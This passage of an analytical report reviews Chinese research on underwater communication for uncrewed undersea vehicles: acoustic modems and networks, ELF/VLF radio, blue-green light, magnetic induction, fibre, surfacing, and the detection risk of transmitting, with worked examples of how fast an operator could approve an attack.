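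The longest Chinese link in Liu and colleagues' study is Harbin's, at 100 km with one wrong bit in 10,000. The modem uses spread spectrum, which represents each bit by a long known sequence. The receiver searches for the whole sequence and can find it in noise that would hide a single pulse, but sending a long sequence for each bit lowers the data rate. With the 1 kHz of bandwidth available at 100 km and a sequence of 63 elements, a simple version would carry about 16 bits per second. These numbers are only an illustration, because the study does not give the modem's data rate. Liu and colleagues suggest using the modem to collect data from moored instruments and to send commands to UUVs.

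A trial by the Naval Submarine Academy and Laoshan Laboratory comes closest to how a navy might use such equipment. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental application of gliders communication system in South China Sea*, paired an underwater glider with a wave glider, a small surface craft propelled by waves, so that an underwater glider that detected a target could send the target's bearing to shore. The underwater glider sends its message to the wave glider by sound, and the wave glider forwards it by satellite. Commands travel the other way, and the wave glider can also measure the underwater glider's position.

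The team tested the acoustic part in 2024, in about 1,800 metres of water. They limited the glider's dives to 850 metres and had it transmit at ten depths, starting at 5 metres. It used a slow, non-coherent modem that sent 200 bits per second. The glider switched between two transducers in its tail so that one pointed upwards whether it was diving or climbing. The equipment drew only 5 milliwatts in standby, which matters for a vehicle that stays at sea for months.

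About 80% of attempts succeeded at almost all depths within 3 km. That is less than a third of the modem's nominal range of 10 km, although according to the abstract, communication was reliable beyond 5 km. Even so, a 3 km link from a depth of only a few metres is nearly horizontal, so this result is better evidence of how well a patrolling vehicle could communicate than the deep dives are.

| Trial | Setting | Distance | Data rate | Result |
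|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiaolong | Submersible to ship, 5,000 m and 7,000 m dive series | Several km, steep path | 10 kbit/s | 1 wrong bit in 1,000, then 1 in 10,000 |
| Wukong | UUV in the Mariana Trench | 15 km | 2 kbit/s | Link achieved |
| Northwestern Polytechnical | Danjiangkou reservoir | 10.8 km | 3 and 4.5 kbit/s | No errors |
| Harbin long-range modem | Horizontal link | 100 km | Not given | 1 wrong bit in 10,000 |
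| Naval Submarine Academy | South China Sea, 1,800 m of water, dives to 850 m | 3 km | 200 bit/s | About 80% of attempts succeeded |

Each trial linked two nodes without a relay. Liu and colleagues give no durations for the four trials they list, so "no errors" might describe a minute or a whole day. *Underwater acoustic communications (2025)* adds that a modem's reliable range depends heavily on the surface, the water column, the depth and the seabed, which is a reason not to apply these figures to another sea.

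### Sharing the channel

A network can extend communication range by relaying messages between nodes, each within easy reach of the next. Researchers recognised early on that this suited underwater communication. Li, Li and Zhang (2006), in *Development and applications of underwater acoustic sensor network*, recommended the approach to Chinese readers, using the American naval network Seaweb as their example. A network needs rules for deciding which node may transmit (medium access), choosing a message's path (routing) and getting the message out of the water through a gateway.

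Medium access is hard because nodes share one narrow channel and cannot detect each other's transmissions promptly. In a radio network, a node can listen for a moment and transmit if the channel is quiet. Under water, sound takes two seconds to travel 3 km, so a node that far from a transmitter may find the channel quiet and start transmitting too. *Time Reversal based MAC for Multi-Hop Underwater Acoustic Networks (2019)* finds that listening first therefore loses many packets under heavy traffic. Its proposed alternative lost under 8% on average, but only in a simulation of 20 nodes with 1 km hops.

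The usual solution is to give each node its own time slot. *An Asynchronous Triggered MAC Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Networks*, from Jilin University, credits this approach with numerous offshore trials, so it has a much better practical record than most of its rivals. Its weakness is waiting. A slot has to cover the sending of the packet, its journey, the acknowledgement and the acknowledgement's journey back:

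$$T = t_{\text{packet}} + 2\,\frac{d}{c} + t_{\text{ack}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance and $c$ the speed of sound. Jilin's node sends a 200-byte packet in 1.6 seconds. At its maximum range of 5.5 km, the round trip adds another 7.3 seconds. Even if transmitting the acknowledgement takes no time, the 1 kbit/s link delivers only about 180 bits per second. If ten such nodes take turns, each gets about 18 bits per second.

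Keeping clocks synchronized is a further difficulty, because each node must start its slot on time. Small clock errors accumulate, and correcting them requires messages that take up channel time. The Jilin team's protocol, AT-MAC, does not need a common clock. A node opens its own slot when it is about to transmit and closes it after one packet and its acknowledgement. Different nodes' slots can overlap as long as their signals don't collide on arrival.

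Collisions are hard to predict because two packets can reach the receiver together, a packet can arrive while the receiver is sending an acknowledgement, or an acknowledgement can collide with another signal on its way back. AT-MAC trains its nodes by trial and error to transmit when none of these is likely. The team ran the trained software on a computer small enough to fit in a node, but measured the performance gain in simulations built from field data.

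### Choosing a path

A routing protocol determines which nodes repeat a message. In vector-based forwarding, only nodes inside an imaginary pipe between the sender and the destination repeat it. Depth-based routing is simpler because each node needs only its own depth. A node repeats messages that came from below, so they move up to the surface.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison, both methods perform poorly where nodes are sparse. With vector-based forwarding, a message can reach an empty stretch of water and have no way round it. Depth-based routing also uses the nodes near the surface so heavily that their batteries fail. A handful of vehicles spread along a strait would be a very sparse network, and a vehicle that has been submerged for days may not have an accurate enough position estimate to determine whether it is inside the pipe used by vector-based forwarding.

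In the patrol example, suppose the ship is still 30 km from the vehicle, but five relays divide the distance into hops of 5 km, a distance Jilin's node could cover. The 100-byte report takes 0.8 seconds to send on each hop. Sound still takes 20 seconds to travel the 30 km, so the report reaches the ship after about 25 seconds, slightly later than over a direct link at the same data rate. But relaying replaces a 30 km link that might not work with shorter ones that probably do.

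However, if each hop succeeds 80% of the time, as in the glider trial, all six succeed only 26% of the time. Allowing up to three attempts per hop raises this to 95% and adds about 11 seconds on average, provided that the acknowledgements get through and no node has to wait to transmit. A good multi-hop network might therefore deliver a short report in well under a minute, but sending a large image, which takes 500 packets, would still be impractical.

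One way to reduce these losses is network coding, in which a relay sends mathematical mixtures of packets instead of repeating them unchanged. If a message has three packets, any three independent mixtures can reconstruct it, so it doesn't matter which ones get lost. *Random-Linear-Network-Coding-based Cooperative Reliable Transmission Protocol for Underwater Acoustic Communication Networks* applies this to a message sent to two destinations over three to seven hops, each losing 10% to 50% of packets. In the harder cases, the rate at which both destinations received the data rose by up to about 50%, and each success took up to 40% fewer transmissions. These results come from simulation, and the researchers leave moving nodes and realistic channel changes to future work.

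A gateway completes the path with a radio, a satellite terminal or a cable. The surface end is often easier to power because it can use solar panels. Those on the wave glider that serves as a gateway in the South China Sea trial supply up to 200 watts. But if the gateway breaks down or drifts out of range, the message gets no further, even if the relays below it are working well.

### Learning algorithms and the shortage of trials

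Many researchers now propose using artificial intelligence for routing, so that a network could learn which paths work as conditions change. Zhao, Chen and colleagues at Xiamen University reviewed Chinese and foreign work on this approach in *Exploration of Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Underwater Acoustic Network Routing Protocols* (2025). They conclude that the algorithms can save energy and shorten delays, but that most of the evidence still comes from simulations.

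Of the 59 schemes in their tables, 57 have been tested only in simulation. Han Duoliang and colleagues tested theirs on five nodes in a lake, and an Italian-led team, Di Valerio, Lo Presti and colleagues, used six nodes at sea. The simulated networks are often far bigger and denser. Several have hundreds of nodes in a cube of water 500 metres on a side, and one has 15,000 in a cube 800 metres on a side. No navy is likely to build networks this dense, in which a message nearly always has another node nearby to relay it.

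Zhao and colleagues also object to assumptions in many schemes. An algorithm may need every node's position and remaining battery charge, but collecting that information uses the same slow channel the algorithm is supposed to relieve. Deep learning can also need more computing power and memory than a small node has. They recommend simpler algorithms, better simulators and small sea trials, because laying and recovering hundreds of nodes would cost too much.

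### China's standing in the field

Chinese researchers' assessments of their own progress have not steadily improved. In 2001, the Xiamen team claimed that its results were roughly level with the best abroad. In 2019, Zhu and Wu put China about five years behind the United States and other countries in both theory and products, though the gap is "at least" five years in the English version of their abstract. Zhu leads the Institute of Acoustics team that worked on Shenhai Yongshi, so he had little reason to understate the quality of Chinese modems.

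In 2024, Liu and colleagues still put the lag at about five years, but only in turning research into mature products. They no longer mention a lag in theory. If both estimates are right, China has kept pace in equipment but has not caught up. The newer estimate may also be partly taken from the 2019 article, since Liu and colleagues cite it and give very similar advice on algorithms, protocols, trials and transducers. They also recommend more state support, which gives them a reason to stress weaknesses.

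Liu and colleagues' comparison of commercial modems partly supports this judgement. The American firm Teledyne Marine sells modems with data rates from 80 bit/s beyond 6 km to 15.4 kbit/s beyond 2 km. Britain's Sonardyne offers 9 kbit/s within 5 km and modems that can operate under water for up to four years. These rates are no better than those in the best Chinese trials, but customers can buy a tested modem for a given distance and leave it in the sea for years. Liu and colleagues credit one Shenzhen company with a comparable range of products, though they quote only a theoretical error rate for good water conditions. They add that China still imports many of the sensors and processors in such equipment and could lose access to them in an embargo.

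The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI, 2023) found that one country produced 44.9% of the most influential research papers on undersea wireless communication, about four times the share of the next country. The leading country is almost certainly China, since VOA (2023) quotes the study as giving China "a commanding lead" in key undersea capabilities. For AUVs, the leading country's share was 56.9%, and Harbin Engineering University ranked first among institutions.

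The two kinds of assessment can both be correct because they measure different things. ASPI says in its 2026 update that its tracker counts highly cited papers over five years and does not measure a country's present technical level. The category is also broad. It includes optical and radio links as well as acoustic ones, according to ASPI's *List of Technologies*, and the leading institution in it was in Saudi Arabia. A lead in papers may later become a lead in equipment, but many of the routing schemes that Zhao and colleagues reviewed would count towards the lead in papers even though they have never been tested at sea.

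### Prepared waters and open ocean

These gains are most useful where gateways are already in place. On a 100 km patrol line, ten gateways spaced 10 km apart would keep the vehicle within 5 km of one at all times, which is inside the tested range of Jilin's node. If the reliable range were only 3 km, as in the glider trial, the line would need 17 gateways. A navy watching its own approaches could afford either number, and the vehicle could then send a short report and receive an answer within seconds of finding something.

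Away from such a line, the same modem offers only brief contact. A vehicle travelling at three knots would cross the coverage area of a single node with a 5.5 km range in about two hours. Boeing's Orca can travel about 12,000 km. To cover a voyage of that length, a navy would have to choose the route in advance and place more than a thousand nodes along it.

In contested water, an opponent could also remove the nodes or jam their signals. Liu and colleagues describe work on intercepting acoustic links, jamming them and resisting jamming, and expect future networks to combine all three. A network can survive the loss of some relays if it has several routes, which a short chain leading to one gateway lacks.

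Harbin's 100 km modem is the most promising exception, because it needs no relays. A ship or a shore station has the power to transmit that far, and the vehicle would only have to receive. At the illustrative 16 bits per second, a 100-byte order would take 50 seconds to send and another 67 seconds to travel 100 km. To confirm receipt, the vehicle would have to transmit a reply over the same distance.

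## Links other than sound: light, low-frequency radio, magnetic fields, cables and surfacing

Harbin's long-range modem might carry an order 100 km. Radio can carry one across an ocean, but only at frequencies so low that messages are limited to a few characters. Light is fast enough for live video but reaches only about 100 metres. *6G无处不在* ("6G everywhere"; Ma, Zhang and Wang, 2022) says that long-range, two-way wireless links under water hardly exist, although people have exchanged signals and pictures with Mars.

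### Why seawater stops radio

Dissolved salt makes seawater conduct electricity. A radio wave that enters it drives electric currents through the water, and these turn the wave's energy into heat. The distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to 37% of its starting value (a factor of $1/e$) is the skin depth:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi f \mu \sigma}} \approx \frac{252}{\sqrt{f}}\ \text{metres}$$

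Here $f$ is the frequency in hertz. The magnetic permeability $\mu$ is almost the same in water as in air, at $4\pi\times10^{-7}$ henries per metre. The conductivity $\sigma$ of seawater is about 4 siemens per metre and varies somewhat with temperature and salinity. The signal loses 8.7 dB for each skin depth of water it travels through.

| Frequency | Skin depth | Loss through 10 m | Loss through 100 m |
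|---|---|---|---|
| 76 Hz | 29 m | 3 dB | 30 dB |
| 10 kHz | 2.5 m | 35 dB | 345 dB |
| 1 MHz | 0.25 m | 345 dB | 3,450 dB |

Absorption weakens a 100 kHz sound by about 345 dB over ten kilometres, a loss no transmitter can overcome. Satellites use frequencies far above 1 MHz, so their signals cannot reach a vehicle even a metre underwater. Liu and colleagues put the underwater range of a 2.4 GHz Bluetooth module at tens of centimetres, which seems too high for salt water.

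### Extremely low and very low frequencies

Navies use two low radio bands to communicate with submerged submarines. Very low frequency (VLF) runs from 3 to 30 kHz. Extremely low frequency (ELF) is the usual American name for signals of a few tens of hertz, although Chinese engineers often call 30 to 300 Hz "super low". According to Lincoln Laboratory's *Extremely Low-Frequency Communications*, a history of the American programme, ELF waves travel between the ground and the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. They lose so little energy that one transmitter can reach most of the world.

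Low-frequency radio waves are hard to transmit because an efficient antenna has to be a sizeable fraction of a wavelength long. Its size therefore grows as the frequency falls, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Extremely Low Frequency Communications Program* explains. At 76 Hz, the wavelength is 2,452 miles, or nearly 4,000 km, according to Altgelt's *The World's Largest "Radio" Station*.

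Nobody can build an antenna on that scale, so engineers run a cable for tens of kilometres above ground that conducts poorly, such as granite, and bury both ends. The current returns through the rock, whose resistance makes it spread deep and form a large loop. One American site had more than 28 miles (45 km) of overhead line, according to the U.S. Navy's *Extremely Low Frequency Transmitter Site*. Such an antenna is still tiny compared with the wavelength and wastes nearly all of its power. Liu and colleagues put the transmitter power of these systems in the megawatt range, but the American test transmitter of the 1970s radiated less than one watt.

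Because the signal is so weak and lightning creates constant radio noise, the receiver needs a long time to detect each bit. In December 1972, Lincoln Laboratory engineers sailed from Naples aboard the submarine USS *Tinosa* with an experimental receiver and a long trailing wire. While submerged in the North Atlantic, they decoded a twenty-character message sent from the United States at 76 Hz and 0.03 bits per second. At five bits per character, the message would have taken nearly an hour to receive.

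Liu and colleagues give a rate of about 0.01 bits per second for the American and Russian systems, which use 76 and 82 Hz and reach submarines more than 80 metres down. At that rate, the 100-byte order from the hypothetical patrol would take 22 hours to send. A navy can shorten the message with a codebook agreed in advance. Three bits are enough to select one of eight instructions and take five minutes to send. Altgelt, like Liu and colleagues, says the usual message tells the submarine to come up and receive a fuller one by another route.

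The link is one-way because no submarine can carry a transmitting antenna tens of kilometres long. Receiving is easier because the water weakens lightning noise along with the signal, so an inefficient antenna works until the receiver's own noise becomes the main noise. Even so, Liu and colleagues describe towed antennas more than a kilometre long, which would add a lot of drag to a vehicle 20 or 40 metres long and could snag on fishing gear.

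Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Peking University tested a much smaller receiver, a superconducting sensor that detects extremely weak magnetic fields (*HTcSQUID低频通信接收机和穿墙通信接收实验*, 2014). They put it inside a metal enclosure to imitate the signal loss in rock or water, and it picked up a 99 Hz signal from a one-square-metre coil outside. They argue that such a receiver could make radio practical hundreds of metres below ground. The experiment was laboratory-scale, and a sensor on a moving vehicle would also have to cope with changes in the magnetic field it measures from the Earth as the vehicle turned.

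Liu and colleagues say VLF signals usually penetrate more than 20 metres and can carry telegrams and orders at low speed. Some American and Australian stations reportedly reach 200 to 1,000 bits per second by retuning the antenna as the signal changes frequency. At 200 bits per second, the 100-byte order takes four seconds to send.

Lightning can still corrupt the text. Liu Cuihai, Ma Wenjiao and Ma Xin (2015), two of them at the Naval Submarine Academy, wrote in *甚低频通信系统的差错控制方案及其性能仿真* that the existing VLF system had difficulty delivering tactical messages accurately. They proposed an error-control scheme and tested it in simulation. An armed vehicle that misreads an order could be more dangerous than one that misses it, so orders would need strong error checking even if that made them longer.

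To receive VLF, a vehicle has to come fairly close to the surface or float a wire antenna up towards it. The transmitter is still a large installation on shore. In *交错阵列甚低频信号产生方法研究*, Cui Anjing, Li Daojing and colleagues (2020) put the size of a 10 kHz antenna at around 10 km. They propose producing the same signal with a radar array about 100 metres across, but they intend it for geological surveys and tested it only in simulation.

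### China's extremely low frequency station

China built its first ELF test facility in the 1990s with Russian technology. It later built a much larger station under the Wireless Electromagnetic Method (WEM) project. *极低频探地(WEM)工程* (Zhuo, 2011) describes WEM as national scientific infrastructure for mineral exploration, earthquake prediction and other research. By official figures, the station covers 0.1 to 300 Hz and has two antennas in central China, about 80 and 60 km long and nearly at right angles, each with a 500-kilowatt transmitter.

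In *Key technologies study and implementation of extreme low frequency transmission system*, Liu Yong, Zha Ming and colleagues (2021) describe an extremely low frequency radio station as the world's first civilian station of its kind. They measured its signal over thousands of kilometres and found it 10 to 20 dB stronger than natural signals across China and its main territorial waters. Their abstract discusses geology and earthquakes and does not mention submarines, but they work at a laboratory for low-frequency communication in the Wuhan Maritime Communication Research Institute and published the paper in a journal of ship research.

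The project does support civilian research. Its earthquake branch provided funding for *人工源极低频电磁波场空间分布的计算* (2022), in which Yang Jing, Chen Xiaobin and Zhao Guoze, who work at Chinese earthquake institutes, calculated how artificial ELF signals spread.

Most public claims about submarines come from the South China Morning Post. In *China antenna turns Earth into giant radio station, with signals reaching Guam*, Chen cites an article by Zha's team and reports that receivers on the sea floor, 200 metres down and 1,300 km away, easily picked up the signal. He adds that the designers intended the station to communicate underwater over 3,000 km, far enough to reach Guam. He describes the antenna as more than 100 km long and wide, which does not match the official dimensions.

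Chen mentioned submarines hundreds of metres deep, as well as the civilian uses, in an earlier article. The NZ Herald republished it, so the two versions count as one source. The War Zone's *China's NYC-Sized 'Earthquake Warning System' Array* argues that the station's main purpose may be communication with submarines, especially those carrying nuclear missiles.

The project's engineers report receiving its signal 300 metres down in the South China Sea, and they list military communications among the fields it could serve. Reception at this depth is physically plausible, because 300 metres of seawater weakens a 10 Hz signal by only about 33 dB, compared with 90 dB at 76 Hz. Detecting a steady tone is much easier than decoding a message, though, and none of these accounts includes a data rate.

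The station can therefore very probably signal submerged submarines, whatever it was mainly built for. It remains unconfirmed whether the navy relies on it, and none of the published claims are about uncrewed vehicles.

Another Chinese proposal would use the power grid as the antenna. *Exploration on Long-Wave Transmitting System for Deep-Sea Communication* describes equipment that would let a 110-kilovolt line send a 210 Hz signal while delivering electricity. In a simulation with 300 kW of power, the magnetic field 350 km away and 100 metres under the sea was on the order of a femtotesla, roughly a hundred-billionth of the Earth's field.

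The researchers judge this strong enough for communication. But communication would probably be very slow with the Peking University sensor, which has noise of just under 100 femtoteslas in a band one hertz wide. A one-femtotesla signal would equal the noise only after nearly three hours of averaging, and a five-femtotesla signal after about seven minutes. The physical experiment tested the signalling method at small scale, using 20 watts.

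### Blue-green light

Water absorbs most colours of light within a short distance but lets blue and green through more easily. Plankton, silt and bubbles then scatter some of the remaining light out of the beam. The power left after $r$ metres is approximately

$$P = P_0\,e^{-cr}$$

where the coefficient $c$ combines absorption and scattering. Typical values are about 0.15 per metre in clear ocean, 0.4 near a coast and 2 in a muddy harbour. Over 50 metres, the loss is then about 33, 87 and 430 dB. The formula treats all scattered light as lost, so a broad beam does a little better. Still, a light link that works well off Hainan could fail completely in a silty estuary.

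Laser links are also hard to aim. At 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree moves the centre of the beam by 1.7 metres, far enough to miss a small detector. Liu and colleagues explain that changes in temperature and salinity also bend the beam and make it flicker. Most manufacturers now use light-emitting diodes despite their shorter range, because their wider beams need less careful aiming. Reflecting light off the underside of the sea surface can also avoid the need for exact alignment, but less light reaches the receiver.

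Optical links carry data far faster than any acoustic modem. Liu and colleagues report that a Zhejiang University team sent 9.51 Gbit/s through 10 metres of water in 2017 using red, green and blue light. Researchers at Fudan University reached 2.7 Gbit/s over 34.5 metres with a green laser. Liubo Optoelectronics, a company in Wuhan, sells modems with maximum ranges of 50, 80 and 100 metres. Britain's Sonardyne claims at least 2.5 Mbit/s over 150 metres for one of its products.

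Some Chinese optical equipment has also been used at sea. The Xi'an Institute of Optics and Precision Mechanics has built modems that pass data between underwater vehicles and collect it from seabed observatories. In 2020, one of its prototypes supported a live television broadcast from the submersible Fendouzhe at a depth of more than 10,000 metres. The prototype's 11,000-metre rating is the depth it can withstand, not its transmission range.

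A patrolling vehicle could use such a modem to unload its recordings. At three knots, it would cross the 300-metre zone around one of Sonardyne's receivers in a little over three minutes. In that time, at 2.5 Mbit/s, it could send about 600 sonar images of 100 kilobytes each. Sending just one of these over the 1 kbit/s acoustic link takes 13 minutes. The vehicle would first have to find the receiver after days of accumulating navigation errors, and the receiver would need its own cable or buoy to pass the images on. Liu and colleagues also warn that an opponent may detect the light.

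A laser on an aircraft or satellite could in principle send an order to a submerged vehicle. The United States studied this alongside ELF, and Lincoln Laboratory developed a filter that passes only an extremely narrow band of colour, so the receiver could pick out the laser. Clouds, waves and murky water all weaken the beam, and the sender needs to know roughly where the vehicle is. Liu and colleagues consider a surface relay the usual solution.

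Lasers for detecting submarines use the same colours as communication lasers, but they fire short pulses into the sea to find a faint reflection or a disturbance in the water. The light has to travel down and back, which doubles the loss in decibels, and a hull reflects only a small part of the light that reaches it. Light from a communication laser travels only one way, to a detector built to receive it. News of a submarine-hunting laser is therefore not evidence that China can communicate with its own vehicles by light, and an optical modem's range is a poor guide to how deep a laser could detect a submarine.

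### Magnetic induction and small antennas

An alternating current in a coil produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in a second coil nearby. A modem can send data by varying the current. Unlike a radio antenna, the coil hardly radiates, so the receiver has to sit inside its local field. In air, the strength of that field at a distance $r$ along the coil's axis is

$$B \approx \frac{\mu m}{2\pi r^3}$$

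where $m$ is the current multiplied by the coil's area and number of turns. Doubling the distance cuts the field to an eighth, a loss of 18 dB. Going from 10 to 100 metres cuts it a thousandfold, or by 60 dB. In seawater, the skin-depth loss comes on top. Increasing the current helps surprisingly little, because a tenfold increase only about doubles the range even in air.

Magnetic-field communication has several advantages over sound. The field spreads at close to the speed of light, with negligible Doppler shift and few echoes. Silt and temperature have little effect on the field, which also passes through the sea surface. The coils can be small, but reception weakens when they are misaligned, so researchers often combine three at right angles. Liu and colleagues add that nobody can yet intercept such signals. For now, the signals' very short range is probably their main protection.

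In the study by Liu and colleagues, Harbin Engineering University has the best Chinese result, sending 10 kbit/s without errors between coils 20 metres apart through a mixture of materials. The Naval University of Engineering and the China University of Mining and Technology have so far published mainly designs and simulations. Outside China, a 2001 system sent 100 to 300 bits per second over 250 to 400 metres of air and shallow water, but much of the signal loss depends on how much of that distance was air and how much was water. Liu and colleagues put the practical underwater range at tens of metres and say that no country has equipment ready for use.

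*Research progress of small low-frequency transmitting antenna* (Cui Yong, Wu Ming and colleagues, 2020) reviews ways to replace existing low-frequency antennas, which are bulky and use a lot of power, with small ones. One is to spin a permanent magnet, which produces a 320 Hz field at 320 turns a second without needing a large current. Another is to use a voltage to make a small piece of magnetoelectric material vibrate, which produces a changing magnetic field.

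These antennas work only at short range. *Design of a Very Low Frequency Magnetic Induction Communication System* describes a Chinese magnetoelectric antenna that sent 50 bits per second over 11.4 metres at 27.2 kHz. Its comparison of earlier designs includes a spinning magnet that sent 12.5 bits per second over 5 metres, and magnetoelectric devices that reached 18,000 bits per second over 6.5 metres and 300 bits per second over 18 metres.

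The new antenna's field is 165 nanoteslas at one metre. Even in air, it would fall with the cube of distance, to 0.11 nanoteslas at 11.4 metres and 0.00017 at 100 metres. Seawater would add about 65 dB of loss over the 11.4 metres, because the skin depth at the antenna's frequency is only 1.5 metres. Such a device could help two vehicles that are almost touching, or one entering a dock, but it could not replace a shore station.

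Liu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China had not begun work comparable to an American programme on miniature mechanical transmitters. That seems too pessimistic, since the physics journal that ran the 2020 review had already published Chinese-language analyses of spinning magnets and of antennas made from permanently charged material. Liu and colleagues may have been referring only to usable equipment, which would be consistent with the ranges above.

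### Cables and optical fibre

A cable carries signals without sending them through the water. In good optical fibre, a signal loses about 0.2 dB per kilometre, or only 6 dB over 30 km, and takes about 0.15 milliseconds to travel that far. At 1 Gbit/s, the vehicle could send its sonar image in under a millisecond. An operator could watch the sonar as it came in, ask for another pass and approve or refuse an attack, with no noticeable delay.

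Cables restrict a vehicle's movement. A remotely operated vehicle can stay on a thick cable that also supplies power, but drag becomes severe over long distances. A thin fibre that unwinds from a spool inside the vehicle, as with some guided torpedoes, creates much less drag because it lies still in the water behind. At three knots, a vehicle would use up 30 km of fibre in about five and a half hours. Ten days on the hypothetical patrol's line would take over 1,300 km of fibre, which would cross itself repeatedly in water where trawlers work.

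Fibre therefore suits the last few hours before an attack better than a long patrol, provided that a ship, submarine or seabed station is at the other end. The fibre makes no sound and sends nothing through the water for an opponent to intercept, though a ship waiting nearby may give away the operation. It can also break, leaving the vehicle with only its other links, so designers still have to decide what the vehicle does without an operator.

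A vehicle can also make occasional contact through a seabed station. It docks or stops within a few metres, exchanges data by light, magnetic coil or plug, and leaves. This works well in a navy's own waters, where the vehicle has the station's position and engineers can maintain the station. A vehicle that finds a target 50 km away cannot use the station to consult operators from there.

### Surfacing, masts and buoys

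At the surface, the vehicle can use ordinary radio and satellites for two-way contact with headquarters at any distance. It can also correct its position estimate using satellite navigation. Yan and colleagues list satellite, acoustic and radio links as the communication methods large UUVs use today.

If the vehicle on the hypothetical patrol is 100 metres down when it detects the probable submarine, it can reach the surface in a little over three minutes by climbing at three knots with its nose up 20 degrees. Sending the 100-kilobyte image then takes five and a half minutes over a 2.4 kbit/s satellite link, or eight seconds over a 100 kbit/s link. If connecting and thinking took no time, the person could answer about nine minutes after the detection with the slower link, or about three and a half minutes after it with the faster one.

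A target moving at 10 metres per second would cover 5.2 km or 2 km while the vehicle surfaced and sent the image, compared with 8.4 km if the vehicle sent it over the 1 kbit/s acoustic link. Surfacing is much slower for the short report alone. The target would move 1.9 km while the vehicle climbed, but about 400 metres during an acoustic exchange.

Surfacing is therefore quicker than sound for showing someone the evidence, though not for getting a yes or no. But the vehicle may lose the contact as it climbs, because sonar conditions change with depth. It then needs another three minutes to return, and may no longer be able to find the submarine that the approval covers.

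Surfacing may also expose the vehicle. Aircraft, ships and satellites can detect its hull or mast with cameras or radar, and a receiver may pick up its transmission. Raising only a mast leaves less to see, but the vehicle has to hold steady just below the surface while waves wash over the antenna. The HSU100's two retractable masts suggest that its designers expect it to come up this way, but nobody outside the programme has confirmed what the masts carry.

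A buoy on a line lets the vehicle stay deeper. But the buoy is visible at the surface, and the line has to be longer than the vehicle's depth because the current and the vehicle's motion pull the line back. A disposable buoy can delay its transmission to give the vehicle time to move away. The vehicle can't receive a reply from that buoy unless it stays within acoustic range or keeps a line attached.

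Headquarters cannot make a submerged vehicle surface unless some other link reaches it. If the vehicle surfaces every twelve hours, a new order is delayed by six hours on average and twelve at most. Headquarters could shorten the delay by using an ELF or VLF signal to order the vehicle up at once, as navies already do with crewed submarines. The same kind of one-way signal could recall an armed vehicle if it was monitoring the right frequency.

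### Quantum and neutrino links

In their roadmap for large UUVs, Yan and colleagues list underwater quantum and neutrino communication as future technologies. They describe no trial of either, and neither should be counted as a current capability of Chinese vehicles.

Quantum communication usually means sending encryption keys as single particles of light, so that eavesdropping disturbs them and can be detected. Water absorbs and scatters these particles as it does other light. In 2017, physicists in Shanghai sent such light through about three metres of seawater in a tank and showed that quantum states can survive a short trip. This might one day make optical links more secure, but it does not overcome light's limited range in water, and quantum entanglement cannot carry a message by itself.

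Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost anything, including the whole Earth, which also makes them extremely hard to detect. In 2012, physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, used a particle accelerator to send the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock at about 0.1 bits per second. Their detector weighed well over 100 tonnes, more than an Orca undersea vehicle, and sat only about a kilometre from the source. A vehicle would need a far more sensitive receiver, and it could never carry the accelerator needed to reply.

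### Orders and evidence

In the table, "order" means a short instruction, and "evidence" means a sonar image or recording that lets a person judge a target without relying on the vehicle's description.

| Link | Reach | Can it deliver an order? | Can it return evidence? | Chinese results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, for comparison | Kilometres, sometimes tens of kilometres | Yes | Short reports easily, images slowly | Sea trials |
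| ELF radio | Thousands of kilometres, to 100 m deep or more | Yes, as a brief code | No | Reported reception at 200–300 m depth, no published data rate |
| VLF radio | Thousands of kilometres, to about 20 m deep | Yes, as short text | No | Error control tested in simulation |
| Blue-green light | Up to about 100 m in clear water | Yes | Yes | Commercial modems and deep-sea use |
| Magnetic induction | Up to tens of metres | Yes | Small files at best | Short-range experiments |
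| Cable or fibre | Length of the cable | Yes | Yes, including live sonar | Cabled vehicles since 1981 |
| Surface radio or satellite | Worldwide | Yes, while the antenna is up | Yes, while the antenna is up | Gliders report by satellite |
| Quantum link | A few metres in a tank | Not in practice | Not in practice | Tank experiment |
| Neutrino link | About 1 km on land | Not in practice | No | Named as a future aim only |

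## How transmitting exposes a vehicle, and Chinese work on concealed signals

Without a cable, a submerged vehicle can report over several kilometres only by sound. Sound spreads in every direction, so an opponent may also detect the message. A navy may therefore order a vehicle to stay silent even when it is able to transmit.

A submerged vehicle can receive an order by sound or low-frequency radio without revealing itself, because receiving makes no noise. It exposes itself only when it replies, even if just to confirm receipt.

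An acoustic modem is likely to be the loudest thing aboard a small electric undersea vehicle. *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025) estimates the noise of a conventional submarine moving at four knots on electric drive. In a 30 Hz band around 100 Hz, its figures add up to about 148 dB on the scale used for underwater sound. A modem radiating one watt evenly in all directions produces about 171 dB, or some 200 times the power. The comparison is rough, because the submarine also makes noise outside that band and the modem's higher-pitched sound fades sooner, but a small electric vehicle is probably quieter than the submarine.

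### Noticing, locating, recognising and reading

An opponent who wants to exploit a transmission can do four separate things with it:

- *Detect* it, which only means noticing more sound than usual.
- *Locate* its source. A single hydrophone gives no direction, but an array of them gives a bearing, and bearings from two arrays cross at the source.
- *Recognise* it as artificial and not, say, a dolphin.
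- *Read* it, which means recovering the bits and breaking any encryption.

Encryption prevents only the last of these. A signal has a low probability of detection if an unintended listener is unlikely to notice it. In their review, *Low Probability of Detection for Underwater Acoustic Communication*, Diamant and Lampe (2018) note that people sometimes confuse this with low probability of interception, which concerns reading the message. Diamant and Lampe add that the existence of a message can itself reveal that a receiver is nearby.

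The longer a vehicle transmits, the easier it is to locate. An array with a bearing error of two degrees places a source 10 km away to within about 350 metres on either side of the bearing line. If the vehicle sends one short burst and moves off at three knots, an hour later it could be anywhere in a circle of about 97 square kilometres. A 13-minute image transmission gives the opponent time to take many bearings and perhaps to send an aircraft.

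### Why a listener can hear farther than the receiver

The intended receiver has to get nearly every bit right, whereas a listener only has to decide whether something is there. The simplest listening device, an energy detector, adds up all the sound in a band $W$ hertz wide for $T$ seconds. Random noise averages out over time, so even a weak extra signal eventually stands out. Suppose the listener accepts one false alarm in 10,000 measurements and wants to catch half of all transmissions, the same settings as in the sonar study. The weakest signal it can notice, as a ratio of signal power to noise power, is then about

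$$\text{SNR}_{\text{listener}} \approx \frac{3.7}{\sqrt{WT}}$$

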